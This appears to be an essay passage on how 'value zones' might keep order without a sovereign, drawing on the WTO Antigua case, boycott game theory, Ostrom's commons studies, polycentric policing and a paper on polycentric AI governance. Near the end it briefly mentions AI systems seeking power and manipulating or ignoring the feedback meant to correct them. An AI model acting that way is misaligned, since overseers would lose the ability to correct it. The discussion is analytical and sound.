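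The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets a member that wins a case withhold benefits from the loser. In March 2003, Antigua and Barbuda, a small Caribbean state, brought a complaint against the United States, the largest economy in the world, over its restrictions on internet gambling. Antigua and Barbuda won, and in December 2007 an arbitrator decided how far it could retaliate, according to the chronology in the WTO Center's *United States — Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*.

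The arbitrator allowed Antigua to suspend its intellectual-property obligations to the United States up to a value of $21 million a year. Antiguan businesses could have copied American works such as films or software without paying the owners. Suspending these obligations suits a small country better than a tariff, which would mostly make its own imports more expensive. In 2007 Antigua bought 58.2% of its imports from the United States and sent 23.5% of its exports there.

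By 2011 Antigua had still not used the right. Hathaway and Shapiro think this was partly because the award was a small fraction of what it had asked for, and partly because Antigua had far more to lose from a quarrel. It also relied on the United States for regional security. In August 2026 the United States was still refusing to pay (Wilkinson, 2026, *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming*). If Antigua had used its full allowance every year since the award, it would have withheld nearly $400 million in benefits, which is still very little for an economy the size of the United States'.

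The adjudication worked in this case, since Antigua won and everyone knew it. The punishment failed because the WTO leaves it to the injured party. The other members had no duty to withhold anything from the United States, so Antigua could only punish the United States on its own.

A strong party can also disable the body that judges disputes. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019, when members could not agree on new judges. A country that loses a case can now block the ruling by appealing, because no one can hear the appeal. There have been 25 such appeals, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). In September 2026 the United States blocked the selection of new judges for the hundredth time (McLoone, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*, 2026). The system hasn't collapsed, because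 many countries choose not to appeal so that rulings can take effect, but a country with enough at stake can still appeal to block a ruling.

### Two, three and five zones

Exclusion works only if the target loses more from being cut off from exchange than it gains from the breach, and each boycotter prefers to keep boycotting. Masten and Prüfer point out that a community can't impose a penalty larger than the value of future cooperation with it.

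Suppose there are *n* zones, and in each round every zone deals once with every other. Each of these dealings is worth *v* to both sides. A zone that breaks the rules gains *g* once, and all the others exclude it from the next round on. The breach doesn't pay if

*g* ≤ γ(*n* − 1)*v*.

Now take a bystander, a zone that the breach didn't harm. If it joins the boycott, it keeps its *n* − 2 other partners. If it deals with the target, it gets *w* a round from the target, but the loyal zones exclude it as well from the next round. It prefers to stay loyal if

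*d*(*n* − 2)*v* ≥ *w*.

The table uses a discount factor of 0.9 and takes *v* to be 2.

| Number of zones | Largest gain from a breach that a full boycott deters | Most the target can offer a bystander before it breaks ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | No bystander exists |
| 3 | 36 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 72 | 5.4 |

With two zones, exclusion is the reciprocity described earlier. Adding a third zone doubles the possible penalty, but the single bystander won't keep up the boycott, because ordinary dealings with the target are worth 2, which is more than 1.8. The victim's threat to exclude the bystander is also hard to believe, since carrying it out would leave the victim with no partners. The effective penalty is therefore still 18.

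Demanding compensation helps less here than it might have helped the guilds. A medieval ruler could rob a few embargo breakers and hardly miss their trade, but in a world of three zones, the embargo breaker accounts for half of the target's trade.

A boycott among five zones can hold, but it collapses if one bystander breaks ranks. Each of the other two bystanders can then choose between two loyal partners and two disloyal ones, worth the same per round. Each switches to the disloyal pair because it can deal with all four in the round when it switches. The boycott also fails against a zone whose business is worth more than 2.7 times that of an ordinary partner. This threshold quantifies Hathaway and Shapiro's observation about powerful states, since the members who contribute most are the hardest to exclude.

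Rare contact weakens exclusion further. If the five zones deal with each other once a century and discount the future at 1% a year, the discount factor from one dealing to the next is 0.37. A full boycott can then deter a violation that gains at most 4.7, instead of 72, and a bystander leaves the boycott if the target offers it slightly more than 2.2.

These figures apply to a one-time gain. A zone that seizes territory usually keeps it and gains *g* in every round. The condition for deterrence is then *g* ≤ *d*(*n* − 1)*v*, so extreme patience no longer helps much. If the scores in Nardo's divided cosmos are treated as payoffs per round, the expansive side would gain only 1 by seizing the nearby resources, so exclusion deters it as long as its trade with others is worth about 1.1 a round, roughly 1% of what it has. But if the local side's preferences changed so that it stood to gain 100,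 its trade would have to be worth 111 a round, more than everything it holds.

Self-sufficient zones are the hardest to pressure with a boycott. A zone that can make nearly everything it wants from its own matter may gain very little from exchange, and advanced technology could make most zones like this. Ideas, art and scientific results might be exceptions, because a zone can't always produce them alone, however many resources it uses. A zone could specialise on purpose to stay open to this pressure, but it would have to trust its neighbours not to abuse the power this gives them.

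### When the boycotters collude

That power is the subject of an old dispute about whether private firms could replace the state. In *Law as a Public Good* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen considered a society in which people hire competing protection agencies. To avoid fighting, the agencies would agree on how to settle disputes between their customers and refuse to deal with any agency that rejected the agreement. But they could also refuse to deal with new competitors, and then raise prices together. The network would in effect become a government, whereas in Nozick's account a single dominant agency does.

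Cowen and Daniel Sutter generalised the argument in *The Costs of Cooperation* (1999). Order without a state requires a group that can enforce cooperation, but such a group can also cooperate against outsiders or its own weaker members.

David Friedman replied in *Law as a Private Good* (1994) that agencies wouldn't need a network because each pair could agree on its own arbitrator, and that a cartel would be hard to organise among many agencies. This may be right for a city with dozens of firms, but it is little reassurance for five zones, whose leaders could settle the terms of a cartel in one conversation.

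Bryan Caplan and Edward Stringham, in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (2003), objected that agreeing on a common standard differs from fixing prices. An agreement on a standard enforces itself because a firm that departs from it only hurts itself, while each member of a price-fixing agreement gains by secretly undercutting the others. A group might therefore be able to maintain a common standard but fail to fix prices.

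The distinction is sound, but a boycott falls on the same side of it as a cartel. Boycotters give up profitable business and are tempted to resume it, just as cartel members are tempted to undercut. Boycotters stay loyal because the others would exclude them too if they defected, and the same threat can hold a cartel together. In the calculation above, the condition for loyalty is the same whether or not the target has done anything wrong. Four zones that can jointly exclude a thief can also exclude an innocent fifth zone until it pays them. With the payoffs used here, the fifth would pay up to 8 a round, the whole value of its trade.

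Requiring a judge's ruling before any boycott would help separate punishment from extortion, provided the four zones don't also control the judge. The fifth zone's best protection may be to need the others less. A coalition that can only exclude a zone can't extract more than its trade is worth to that zone, so a nearly self-sufficient zone is hard to punish and also hard to exploit. This limit disappears if the coalition is able and willing to use force.

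## Ostrom's rules for governing a shared resource

Merchants can stop trading with a cheat, but villagers who share a pasture have a harder problem because the cheat's cows go on eating the grass. The pasture is a common-pool resource, meaning it is hard to exclude users and what one user takes is no longer available to others. Fisheries, forests, irrigation canals and unclaimed stars are other examples.

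A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture gets all of its milk but bears only part of the damage it does to the pasture, so every herder has a reason to add too many. Until the 1980s, many scholars thought that only government control or private ownership could prevent this. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied users of shared resources who had instead made and enforced their own rules, in some cases for centuries.

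### Cows at Törbel

Törbel is a village of about 600 people in the Swiss Alps. Its families own their gardens, grain plots and hay meadows privately, but share ownership of the summer pastures and forests. Written records of land rights there go back to 1224, and in 1483 the residents founded an association to regulate the shared land.

Only citizens of Törbel could use the common pastures, and an outsider who bought land there gained no right to them. A regulation of 1517 limited each citizen to as many cows as he could feed through the winter. Winter hay came from a family's own meadows, so nobody could buy cattle in the spring and fatten them on the common grass. The anthropologist Robert Netting, whose fieldwork Ostrom relied on, found the rule still in force in the 1970s.

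The limit is easy to check. Herdsmen look after all the cows on the mountain, and the animals have to be counted immediately because each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how many it sends. A local official fines anyone who exceeds the limit and keeps half of the fine. Families with more cattle usually owe more work on the paths and corrals. Citizens vote on the village statutes, and the cattle owners meet every year to discuss the rules and elect the officials who enforce them.

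The villagers share timber in a similar way. A forester marks the trees that are ready to cut. Teams from the entitled households fell them and pile the logs into roughly equal stacks. The households then draw lots for the stacks. The teams have no reason to make one stack larger than the rest, because they don't know who will get it.

Overgrazing is rare on Swiss common pastures, though the legal details vary from village to village. Where it has happened, sometimes the grazing limits were too loose, and sometimes several villages shared a pasture without rules that covered them all. The second case is closer to the position of value zones.

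### Water at Valencia

Farmers around Valencia, on Spain's dry Mediterranean coast, are more tempted to cheat, because stolen water can save a season's crop. Eighty-four farmers who shared two canals met in a monastery in May 1435 to write down their rules, some of them already old, on who had a right to water, how they would divide it in good years and bad, and what fines offenders would pay.

The right to water belongs to the land, in proportion to its area. When water is fairly short, as it usually is, the farmers along a canal take it in a fixed order from the head to the tail. On his turn, each farmer may take as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready when the water arrives, he waits for the next round. In a severe drought, the canal's officials gradually take over and favour the crops that need water most.

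The next farmer in line usually waits near the canal, where he can easily see what the farmer ahead is doing. Paid guards also patrol. They work for the syndic, an official who is elected by the farmers every two or three years and must farm land on the canal himself.

Disputes go to the Water Tribunal, which has met on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral for centuries. The syndics of seven canals sit as judges, but the syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision. No lawyers take part, many people watch, and the court rules on the spot, applying the fines set out in that canal's rules.

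Records of fines survive from Castellón, further up the coast, where farmers had similar institutions. They list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Officials could impose heavy fines but usually charged a few pennies at most, depending on the offence and probably on what the farmer could afford. About two-thirds of the offenders in a given year appear only once.

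Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had roughly 25 chances a year to steal water. The books record about 200 thefts a year, so farmers took about 0.8% of those 25,000 chances. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even four times the recorded rate would be only 3.2%.

### Nets at Mawelle

The fishers of Mawelle, a village in southern Sri Lanka, also had ingenious rules, but their fishery failed. They fished from the beach with nets half a mile long, each divided into eight shares. The beach had room for only two nets at a time, so the fishers took turns in a sequence that gave each net a chance at the best place at dawn. Three men were murdered in the village during the two years the anthropologist Paul Alexander spent there, but he never saw a dispute about whose turn it was.

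The number of nets was the problem. With 20 nets, each share earns 1/160 of the catch. If a shareholder dies and his two sons divide his share, each son gets 1/320. If one of them takes a share in a new net instead, each son gets 1/168, nearly twice as much, and every other shareholder loses a little.

A 1933 law limited the nets to the 32 then in use, but officials didn't enforce it, and by 1945 there were 71. After repeated petitions from the fishers, an official set a new limit of 77 in 1946. This limit slowed the growth until 1964, when a local entrepreneur asked his member of parliament to support new nets. Two rival factions with political friends soon raised the number from 84 to 108. The other fishers tried to shut out the new nets by restarting the sequence before net 85's turn. This led to a brawl at sea, and police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets were used. In 1971 the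 average net went out only seven times, on a beach where 20 or 30 nets would have been enough.

### The eight principles

The successful communities had very different rules, so Ostrom looked for more general features they shared. She found eight, which she called design principles.

| Principle | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its group of users | Newcomers can't take what the users save by restraint |
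| Rules that fit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to contributions | The limits suit the resource, and users see the burden as fair |
| Users can take part in changing the rules | People who know the resource can correct mistakes |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Cheats expect to be caught, and honest users learn that others are honest |
| Graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence | A lapse costs little, but a habit of cheating costs a lot |
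| Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | Users can agree on what a rule means before they stop obeying it |
| Outside governments respect the users' right to organise | A user can't escape a local rule by appealing to a politician |
| In larger systems, organisation in several nested layers | Users of a side canal can settle its problems, while a wider body manages the river |

The fishers at Mawelle had rules that suited their beach, and everyone could see whose turn it was. But they had no secure limit on new nets, no way to amend the rules on their own, and no protection from politicians.

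Ostrom called the list speculative and did not claim that every principle was necessary. She chose cases that had lasted and then looked for what they had in common, so those cases can suggest the principles but can't test them.

### Why a few pennies can be enough

A fine of a few pennies won't deter a farmer who is about to lose his crop. If the farmers of Castellón had weighed only the fine against the value of the water, many more of them would have stolen. Ostrom's explanation is that most users cooperate conditionally. Each will follow the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as most of the others do, but doesn't want to be the only honest person among cheats.

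A farmer who watches his neighbour protects his own water. He also learns whether it still makes sense to obey the rules, even if he catches nobody. These benefits help explain why users monitor each other, although economists had often assumed that each would leave it to the others. Good rules can also make monitoring almost effortless, as when farmers along a canal take water in turn. Communities that pay guards often let them keep part of the fines. In Japanese villages, the men who patrolled the common forests could demand cash and sake from people they caught.

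Conditional cooperation has to survive some cheating. At Castellón's recorded rate, 1,000 farmers would commit about eight thefts in each round of turns, and the chance of a round with no theft would be about 1 in 3,000 (0.992^1,000). If the farmers had followed grim trigger, cooperation would almost certainly have ended within one round, or about two weeks.

How much cheating users can tolerate depends on the harm it does. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one Japanese village took more from the common forest than the rules allowed. The inspectors said nothing, because they sympathised with their neighbours and expected the trouble to pass. But during a drought in the village of Shiwa, a single farmer who broke the dikes could have ruined others, so all the adult men patrolled together every night. Zones able to do each other great damage would likewise need to watch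 each other constantly.

Graduated sanctions suit this kind of cooperation. A harsh penalty may turn someone against the whole system if he normally obeys and stole only once, in desperation. A small fine stops the theft, shows him that other thieves will probably be caught too, and lets him return to good standing. A Japanese patrolman once found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles for their vegetables in a closed forest. They believed the headman had set the opening day too late to save the crop. As a penalty, the village had them donate to its school.

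A small first fine can also deter more than its size suggests, because the offender loses a clean record. Suppose that stealing water is worth 2 in an ordinary year and 20 in an emergency, that one year in ten brings an emergency, and that guards catch every thief. The fine is 1 for a first offence and 16 for each later one. A farmer who steals in an ordinary year gains 2 and pays 1, but he will then pay 16 instead of 1 for stealing in his first emergency. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the expected present value of that extra 15 is about 7, which exceeds his immediate net gain of 1, so he doesn't steal in an ordinary year. The effect is weaker if guards miss many thefts, and it disappears if the first offence leaves nobody able to punish a second.

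### Testing the principles

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied groups sharing a resource in the laboratory. The title refers to Hobbes's remark that covenants without the sword are only words. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly. Others could not talk but could punish each other, and a third set could talk once and then punish.

Groups that could talk earned much more, although nothing bound anyone to keep a promise, so unenforced agreements worked better than Hobbes expected. Repeated talk helped more than a single conversation. Fines without talk helped much less, because the fines and the cost of imposing them used up much of the group's gains. The groups that did best talked and chose their own system of fines. Zones that negotiated once and then separated would lose the advantage of repeated talk.

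Evidence from real communities broadly supports Ostrom's principles. In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) rated 91 studies from 1 to 5 on how well they supported the principles, and the average was 3.73. They also split three of the principles in two and coded 77 individual cases as successes or failures where the evidence allowed. The table below rearranges their counts.

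| Condition | Successes where it was present | Successes where it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear who the users are | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear where the resource ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
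| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Governments respect the right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Nested layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The evidence is strongest for accountable monitors, since communities that had them almost always succeeded. It is weaker for graduated sanctions, and seven communities failed despite having them.

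These figures don't show that adopting a principle causes success. A community that is good at organising itself may adopt several principles and also do well for other reasons. Poor conditions can also lead a community to adopt a principle. In one set of Indian forests, those with guards were in worse condition, and the researchers concluded that villagers were hiring guards because the forest was already in trouble. Each row also leaves out the many cases in which the original study gave too little information. Cox and his co-authors were at Ostrom's university, though they tried to limit bias by following each study's conclusions and taking the lower score when two coders disagreed.

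Most of the criticism they found was theoretical. Some scholars think fixed boundaries are a poor fit for herders in the Sahel, whose territories overlap and who negotiate access as they go. Another critic described water users in western Zimbabwe who preferred long discussions to penalties, and whose cooperation rested on family ties, shared labour and church groups. Zones with little in common would probably find that approach hard to copy.

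Researchers have also tested AI agents on this problem in a simulation called GovSim. In its fishery, agents repeatedly decide how much to catch, and the fish die out if the group takes too much. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), the original 2024 study found that only a small fraction of models sustained the resource, mostly because the others could not reason about the long-term effects of their catch. Those models are now well out of date. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) used a newer version in which five agents could write and vote on their own rules. This raised the survival of intact groups by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but the advantage disappeared when the fishery could not support all five. The software put the adopted rules into effect, so the experiment is only weak evidence about rules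 that the parties must enforce themselves.

### The state behind the commons

The communities Ostrom studied lived under governments, which may have helped keep order. Swiss cattle owners run their own pastures, but the village, the canton and the federation all accept their right to do so. In another successful case, groundwater users near Los Angeles used lawsuits as well as negotiation to settle who could pump how much. Users may also agree more readily if they expect a government to impose something worse.

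Mansbridge (2014), in *The Role of the State in Governing the Commons*, finds several such roles for the state in Ostrom's own book. The state can provide a place where users can easily negotiate enforceable agreements, and can help monitor users and punish those who break the agreements.

In Ostrom's long-lived cases, no outside authority was present enough to enforce the rules from day to day, so outside enforcement can't explain why so many people obeyed them. Government control could also do harm. When Nepal nationalised its forests, villagers who had previously controlled their use began to overexploit them. The government began returning forests to the villages in 1978, with encouraging results.

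Ostrom's cases are good evidence that people can govern a shared resource without a ruler supervising every user, but they don't show that the same rules would survive with no ruler at all. Medieval farmers in Valencia were ready to fight over water, yet there was much less violence than this would suggest. Their tribunal and guards probably helped keep the peace. Laws against violence may have helped too, since a guard can impose a small fine if he doesn't expect armed retaliation.

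The zones would meet the seventh principle automatically, because no government would exist to overrule their agreements. But they would also get no help from a state, and a very powerful zone could still force the others to admit a friend, as the politicians did at Mawelle.

Size is a further difficulty. Ostrom limited her study to fairly small resources within single countries, the largest with about 15,000 users. She defended the inshore fishers' local rules but accepted that the deep-sea fishery off eastern Canada needed a large government agency to restrict access. Mansbridge argues that there is no state to help with global problems such as climate change, so people must build overarching institutions that do the state's work without losing local knowledge and commitment.

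Canada dealt with foreign fleets in 1976 by claiming jurisdiction over the sea up to 200 miles from its coast, which turned part of a commons into territory. Dividing space into zones would do the same on a much larger scale, if the zones could defend their borders.

### The race for unclaimed stars

Forethought describes a race for unclaimed stars in which each group's spending on speed gives the others a reason to spend more, and much of this spending cancels out. The economist Robin Hanson has called the result "burning the cosmic commons."

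A standard economic model of contests shows how the waste could grow with the number of claimants. Suppose *n* equal claimants compete for resources worth *V*, and each receives a share of them equal to its share of the total spending. A claimant that spends *x* while the others together spend *Y* ends up with

*Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

This is greatest when *VY* = (*x* + *Y*)². The claimants are equal, so *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x*. Each therefore spends *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*², and together they use up *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

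| Claimants | Share of the resources burned | What each keeps after a race | What each gets from an equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 4% | 20% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.01% | 1% |

A real race could waste less, because a claimant that starts far behind can't overtake a rival already close to a star, however many resources it uses, so it may not try.

A small group can agree not to race more easily than a large one. Two claimants have one relationship to settle, five have ten, and a hundred have 4,950. Each of two claimants also knows that there will be no agreement if it refuses, whereas one of a hundred may hope that the others will hold back anyway. Members of a small group are also less tempted to break the agreement later. If everyone else holds back, a cheat might take nearly everything with little effort, which would double its share in a group of two but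 multiply it by a hundred in a group of a hundred.

The claimants would have to keep their number from growing. Mawelle's fishers built more nets partly because sons did not want to split their father's share, and groups that broke away from a zone might demand new stars for the same reason. Traditional Japanese villages gave rights in the common land to households rather than individuals, and no household could divide without the village's permission. Zones could fix each founder's share, so a zone that split would have to divide what it already had.

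They could also choose rules that are easy to check. Fishers at Port Lameron in Nova Scotia divide their waters by type of gear, because other fishers can see what gear a boat is using but can't easily weigh its catch. Claimants to the stars could likewise divide the sky by direction, instead of limiting how much fuel each may burn.

Distance would still defeat this monitoring. Suppose two zones are *S* light years apart, and one of them sends a probe to a star between them that lies *a* light years from its own home. At a fraction *v* of the speed of light, the probe takes *a*/*v* years to arrive. News of the launch takes *S* years to reach the other zone. The news arrives before the probe does only if

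*v* < *a*/*S*.

A probe travelling faster than half the speed of light reaches a star halfway between the zones before the other zone hears that it has left. If the probe travels at nine-tenths of the speed of light, the other zone gets a warning only for stars in the last tenth of the way to its home. The farmer who waits by the canal can object while his neighbour is still taking the water, but a distant zone would often learn of a theft only after it was complete, unless somebody had left a guard at the star.

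The length of the delay also matters. If a cheat takes stars one after another, a neighbour ten light years away could impose a small penalty after about ten years, before the cheat had gone far. A zone across the galaxy would respond after roughly 100,000 years, when small penalties would be of little use. Ostrom thought it almost impossible to get the rules right at the first attempt, or even after several, and zones that far apart would struggle to correct a bad rule because a proposal and its answer would take about 200,000 years.

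The successful communities Ostrom studied had other advantages that zones might lack. Their members shared a past, expected their grandchildren to use the same land, and did not differ greatly in wealth, skills or ethnicity. Zones might plan far ahead, but their values would differ by definition, and their power might differ too.

Most of these obstacles are smaller in the solar system. Claimants to asteroids or orbital slots could take a breach to court within weeks and change rules that failed. They could start with small penalties, because one wrongly taken asteroid would leave plenty to bargain over. An agreement about distant stars would also be easiest to reach in the solar system, before anyone left and while the parties could still inspect one another's probes.

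## Many overlapping authorities: what makes governance polycentric

One association can manage a pasture, but a city usually needs many public bodies because its problems differ in scale. Supporters of polycentric governance argue that many independent but overlapping bodies can keep order without anyone in overall command. Most of their evidence comes from American cities, which had state and federal governments above them. Value zones would have no government above them, and if territory were divided cleanly among them, their authority might overlap very little.

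### From science to city government

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in 1951, as Aligica and Tarko recount in *Polycentricity* (2012). His main example was science. Nobody directs scientists as a whole, but each adjusts to what the others have found, and they share the aim of discovering the truth. Polanyi thought no authority could steer them towards it, because nobody knows in advance what they will discover. He used similar reasoning against central economic planning.

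Vincent Ostrom, a political scientist and Elinor's husband, applied the idea to government with Tiebout and Warren in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). Reformers at the time complained that the typical American metropolis was a "crazy-quilt pattern" of cities, counties and special districts. They wanted to merge these into one large government, sometimes nicknamed "Gargantua". The three replied that overlap can be useful because different services work best at different scales. Patrol officers benefit from knowing the people on their street, but a crime laboratory needs more cases than one suburb can supply.

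Suppose a town runs its own police force, buys laboratory work from the county and lets an outside auditor check its crime figures. The town can hire another laboratory if the county's is slow, and it can copy a neighbouring town's patrol method if that method works better. The auditor can expose false figures because he doesn't answer to the police chief, and a resident with a complaint can take it to a court that neither the resident nor the town controls.

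Under the 1961 definition, formally independent governments form a system only to the extent that they respond to each other's competition, make contracts, cooperate, or use central mechanisms to settle their conflicts.

### Small and large police forces

In the 1970s, before she applied the idea to shared resources, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested it on police forces. Reformers wanted to replace small suburban departments with large professional ones. In *Community, Public Services and Responsiveness*, Ostrom (1974) reviewed research on big-city departments that already followed this design. In Chicago, five years of reform improved sergeants' opinion of how the department was run, but the share who thought it important that citizens liked them fell from 80% to 60%. In New York, 80% of experienced patrolmen thought it impossible to follow the 400-page rule book exactly and still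 work efficiently. Yet 55% of those with two years' service agreed that an officer should never deviate from it, for his own good.

Ostrom proposed having large and small police departments serve the same area, rather than simply breaking up the large forces. She also wanted audits of police reports and an independent agency to hear complaints.

To find out whether small police departments did better, Ostrom and Gordon Whitaker needed neighbourhoods that were alike except for who policed them. When Indianapolis merged with the surrounding county, a few towns kept their own services, so the researchers compared three of these towns with three city neighbourhoods of similar size and make-up. They used the usual measures of police performance and also surveyed residents about their experiences with officers. The small forces did better on most measures and about as well on the rest, according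 to Reason's *Centralized Policing Is the Wrong Solution*.

The team then extended the work to other cities. In St. Louis in 1972, it studied 29 departments serving 44 neighbourhoods, matching the neighbourhoods by home ownership and the age of residents. Ostrom reported that in all these comparisons, the team never found a large centralised department that did better on multiple indicators than smaller departments serving similar neighbourhoods. In a wider study of 80 metropolitan areas, efficiency was greatest where many departments handled direct services such as patrol and a few handled radio communication and laboratory work.

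These results are good evidence against merging everything, but they test size more than overlap. In the 80 areas, two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. Most departments had their own territory, as zones would, and relied on larger bodies for specialist help. The matching also does not rule out other explanations. For example, a town that chooses to keep its own police may have more engaged residents than a city neighbourhood with the same incomes and ages.

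*Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) reports that community policing, which the Ostrom team's findings had supported, proved generally ineffective once it became widespread. The article attributes this to strategic interaction among federal, state and local police. A small force may pay less attention to its residents if a larger force can reward it for other things.

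### Climate policy without a world government

Climate policy resembles the zones' situation more closely, because no world government can compel countries to cut emissions. In 2009 Elinor Ostrom argued against waiting for a single global treaty. She thought cities, regions, firms and households could start at once, since many cuts bring local benefits, such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills. Small efforts would show which policies worked and help people trust that others were doing their part. She also recognised that strict local rules can push emissions elsewhere, as when a factory moves somewhere with weaker rules.

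The Paris Agreement of 2015 partly fits this approach. Each country chooses its own target and has to report its progress, but faces no penalty for missing the target. The United States left for the second time in January 2026, and the other members had no way to make it stay. Some American states and cities kept their own climate policies, which is the kind of backup that overlapping authorities can provide. But all countries' pledges combined still fall short of what the agreement's temperature goals require.

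Ostrom's argument is strongest where a party benefits from doing its share. A zone would benefit from preventing accidents that could destroy it along with its neighbours, but it would see no benefit in giving up a practice that only outsiders consider cruel.

### The conditions that theorists add

Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity*, written about a decade after the 1961 article, sets out three conditions for a polycentric system to organise itself. People must be free to set up new decision centres, have reasons to enforce the general rules, and be able to change those rules in an orderly way.

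The first condition seems to conflict with Elinor Ostrom's finding that shared resources need a clearly limited group of users. Zones could meet both requirements by closing the list of those who can claim stars while letting anyone found a new court, monitoring service or scientific body.

Aligica and Tarko identify three features that every polycentric system has: different centres put different ideas into practice, lower bodies make their everyday decisions without permission from above, and members find the common rules useful. Other features vary, and some versions look more likely than others to break down into central rule or violent disorder. The table applies their list to value zones.

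| Feature | Sturdier version | More fragile version | Probable position of zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Each member has its own | All members share one | Sturdier |
| Jurisdiction | Overlapping | Divided by territory | More fragile |
| Rule makers | Members | Outsiders | Sturdier for the founders |
| Decisions | Individual or by consensus | By majority | Sturdier if each zone has a veto |
| Entry | Free or unavoidable | On merit | Unclear |
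| Exit | Free | Restricted | Sturdier, though a zone that leaves also escapes the rules |
| Information | Public | Private | More fragile over long distances |

The first row may seem surprising, since zones would exist because their values differ. Aligica and Tarko argue that a system built around one common purpose can collapse when members stop believing in that purpose, whereas members with separate purposes can keep using the same rules. Their argument is conceptual and doesn't show how often real systems fail.

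### Whether shared rules amount to a sovereign

In American cities, the shared rules had something close to a sovereign behind them, because officials could eventually have forced a town to obey a court order. Aligica and Tarko observe that outsiders often enforce the rules, as when a judge settles a dispute between firms. A polycentric system then depends either on another working system or on a recognised mutual interest, and zones would have only the mutual interest.

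A system has a sovereign if someone can force its strongest member to comply with the rules, whatever that enforcer is officially called. If the other members can only withdraw benefits when the strongest refuses, the system has no sovereign. Shared rules can therefore exist without a sovereign, but they must then be self-enforcing, and the limits on reciprocity and boycotts apply to them too.

The concept of polycentricity can't show that zones would meet this requirement. For Aligica and Tarko, only peaceful forms of anarchy are polycentric, and a system stops being polycentric once its members no longer find the rules useful. Tarko (2015), in *Polycentric Governance*, likewise uses the term only for productive unplanned orders, in which common rules limit free riding and harm to others. On these definitions, polycentric systems succeed partly because systems that fail aren't counted as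 polycentric. An essay from UC Davis makes the related criticism that researchers should find out which structures work in which settings instead of reflexively assuming that polycentric systems are good.

Overlap also causes problems. Coordinating many bodies takes time and money, especially if they are far apart, and when several share a task, each can blame the others if it goes badly. New layers of authority can weaken rules that already worked. On the Northern Reef of Palau, a small Pacific state, governments and conservation groups have joined village fishers in managing the fishery. The higher authorities lack the capacity to carry out the rules they make, which may make the fishers less willing to comply.

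A powerful member can cancel the benefits of overlap by capturing several bodies at once. Suppose three monitors each have a 20% chance of missing a breach. If they miss breaches independently, all three miss the same one only 0.8% of the time. But if there is also a 10% chance that one powerful zone controls all three, a breach goes unreported about 10.7% of the time. Adding more monitors can't bring that rate below 10%, so zones would do better to have different parties choose and pay for the monitors.

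### A quilt instead of a single set of values

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) recommend polycentric governance for AI in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they don't write on its behalf. They argue that much work on AI safety assumes that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on what is right, an assumption they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They doubt it, and the same doubt leads other writers to propose value zones.

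They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. The comparison doesn't prove that values will never converge. As evidence, they cite disagreements that persist despite more education, information and time to think, and they recommend planning as if such disagreements will last.

For AI, this means many specialised systems instead of one that behaves the same way everywhere. A mildly offensive joke might be acceptable from a program that helps write comedy but not from one that gives technical support. Communities would shape the norms of the systems they use, which would keep learning from approval and disapproval. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators would each have some authority over them. The quilt in the title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing one together.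 The paper uses the quilt as a model of a healthy society, although the urban reformers of 1961 used the image as an insult.

Leibo and colleagues expect powerful agents, human or artificial, to seek more power, so they focus less on removing that motive than on preventing any one group from dominating the others. They also consider AI systems strong enough to manipulate or ignore the feedback meant to correct them, and propose decentralised feedback that becomes stronger when somebody tries to manipulate it. This describes well what a society would need, but doesn't explain how to build it.

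Their account of what holds diverse societies together also includes coercion. One of their examples is the American federal government enforcing school desegregation against local resistance. Some of what holds these societies together therefore comes from a sovereign, and the example doesn't show that zones could manage without one.

### What a clean partition leaves out

The communities that Leibo and colleagues describe live among one another and constantly have to settle their differences, whereas value zones would move apart. If each zone has its own territory, courts and monitors, and no outside body has a role there, their authorities are independent but don't overlap. Nobody can check or replace the authority inside a zone, or appeal its decisions. Such a partition creates several separate governments, each supreme in its own territory, rather than a polycentric system.

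In Aligica and Tarko's account, decision centres can divide territory by agreement and still be polycentric, provided they have common rules and meet the other conditions. If they only divide the space, they share no rules except the borders. Elinor Ostrom, in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, also treats parallel groups of local users separately from polycentric systems. Parallel groups can each try something different, but one group has no regular way to stop another from harming it.

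Zones would need to add some overlapping bodies.

| Body | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
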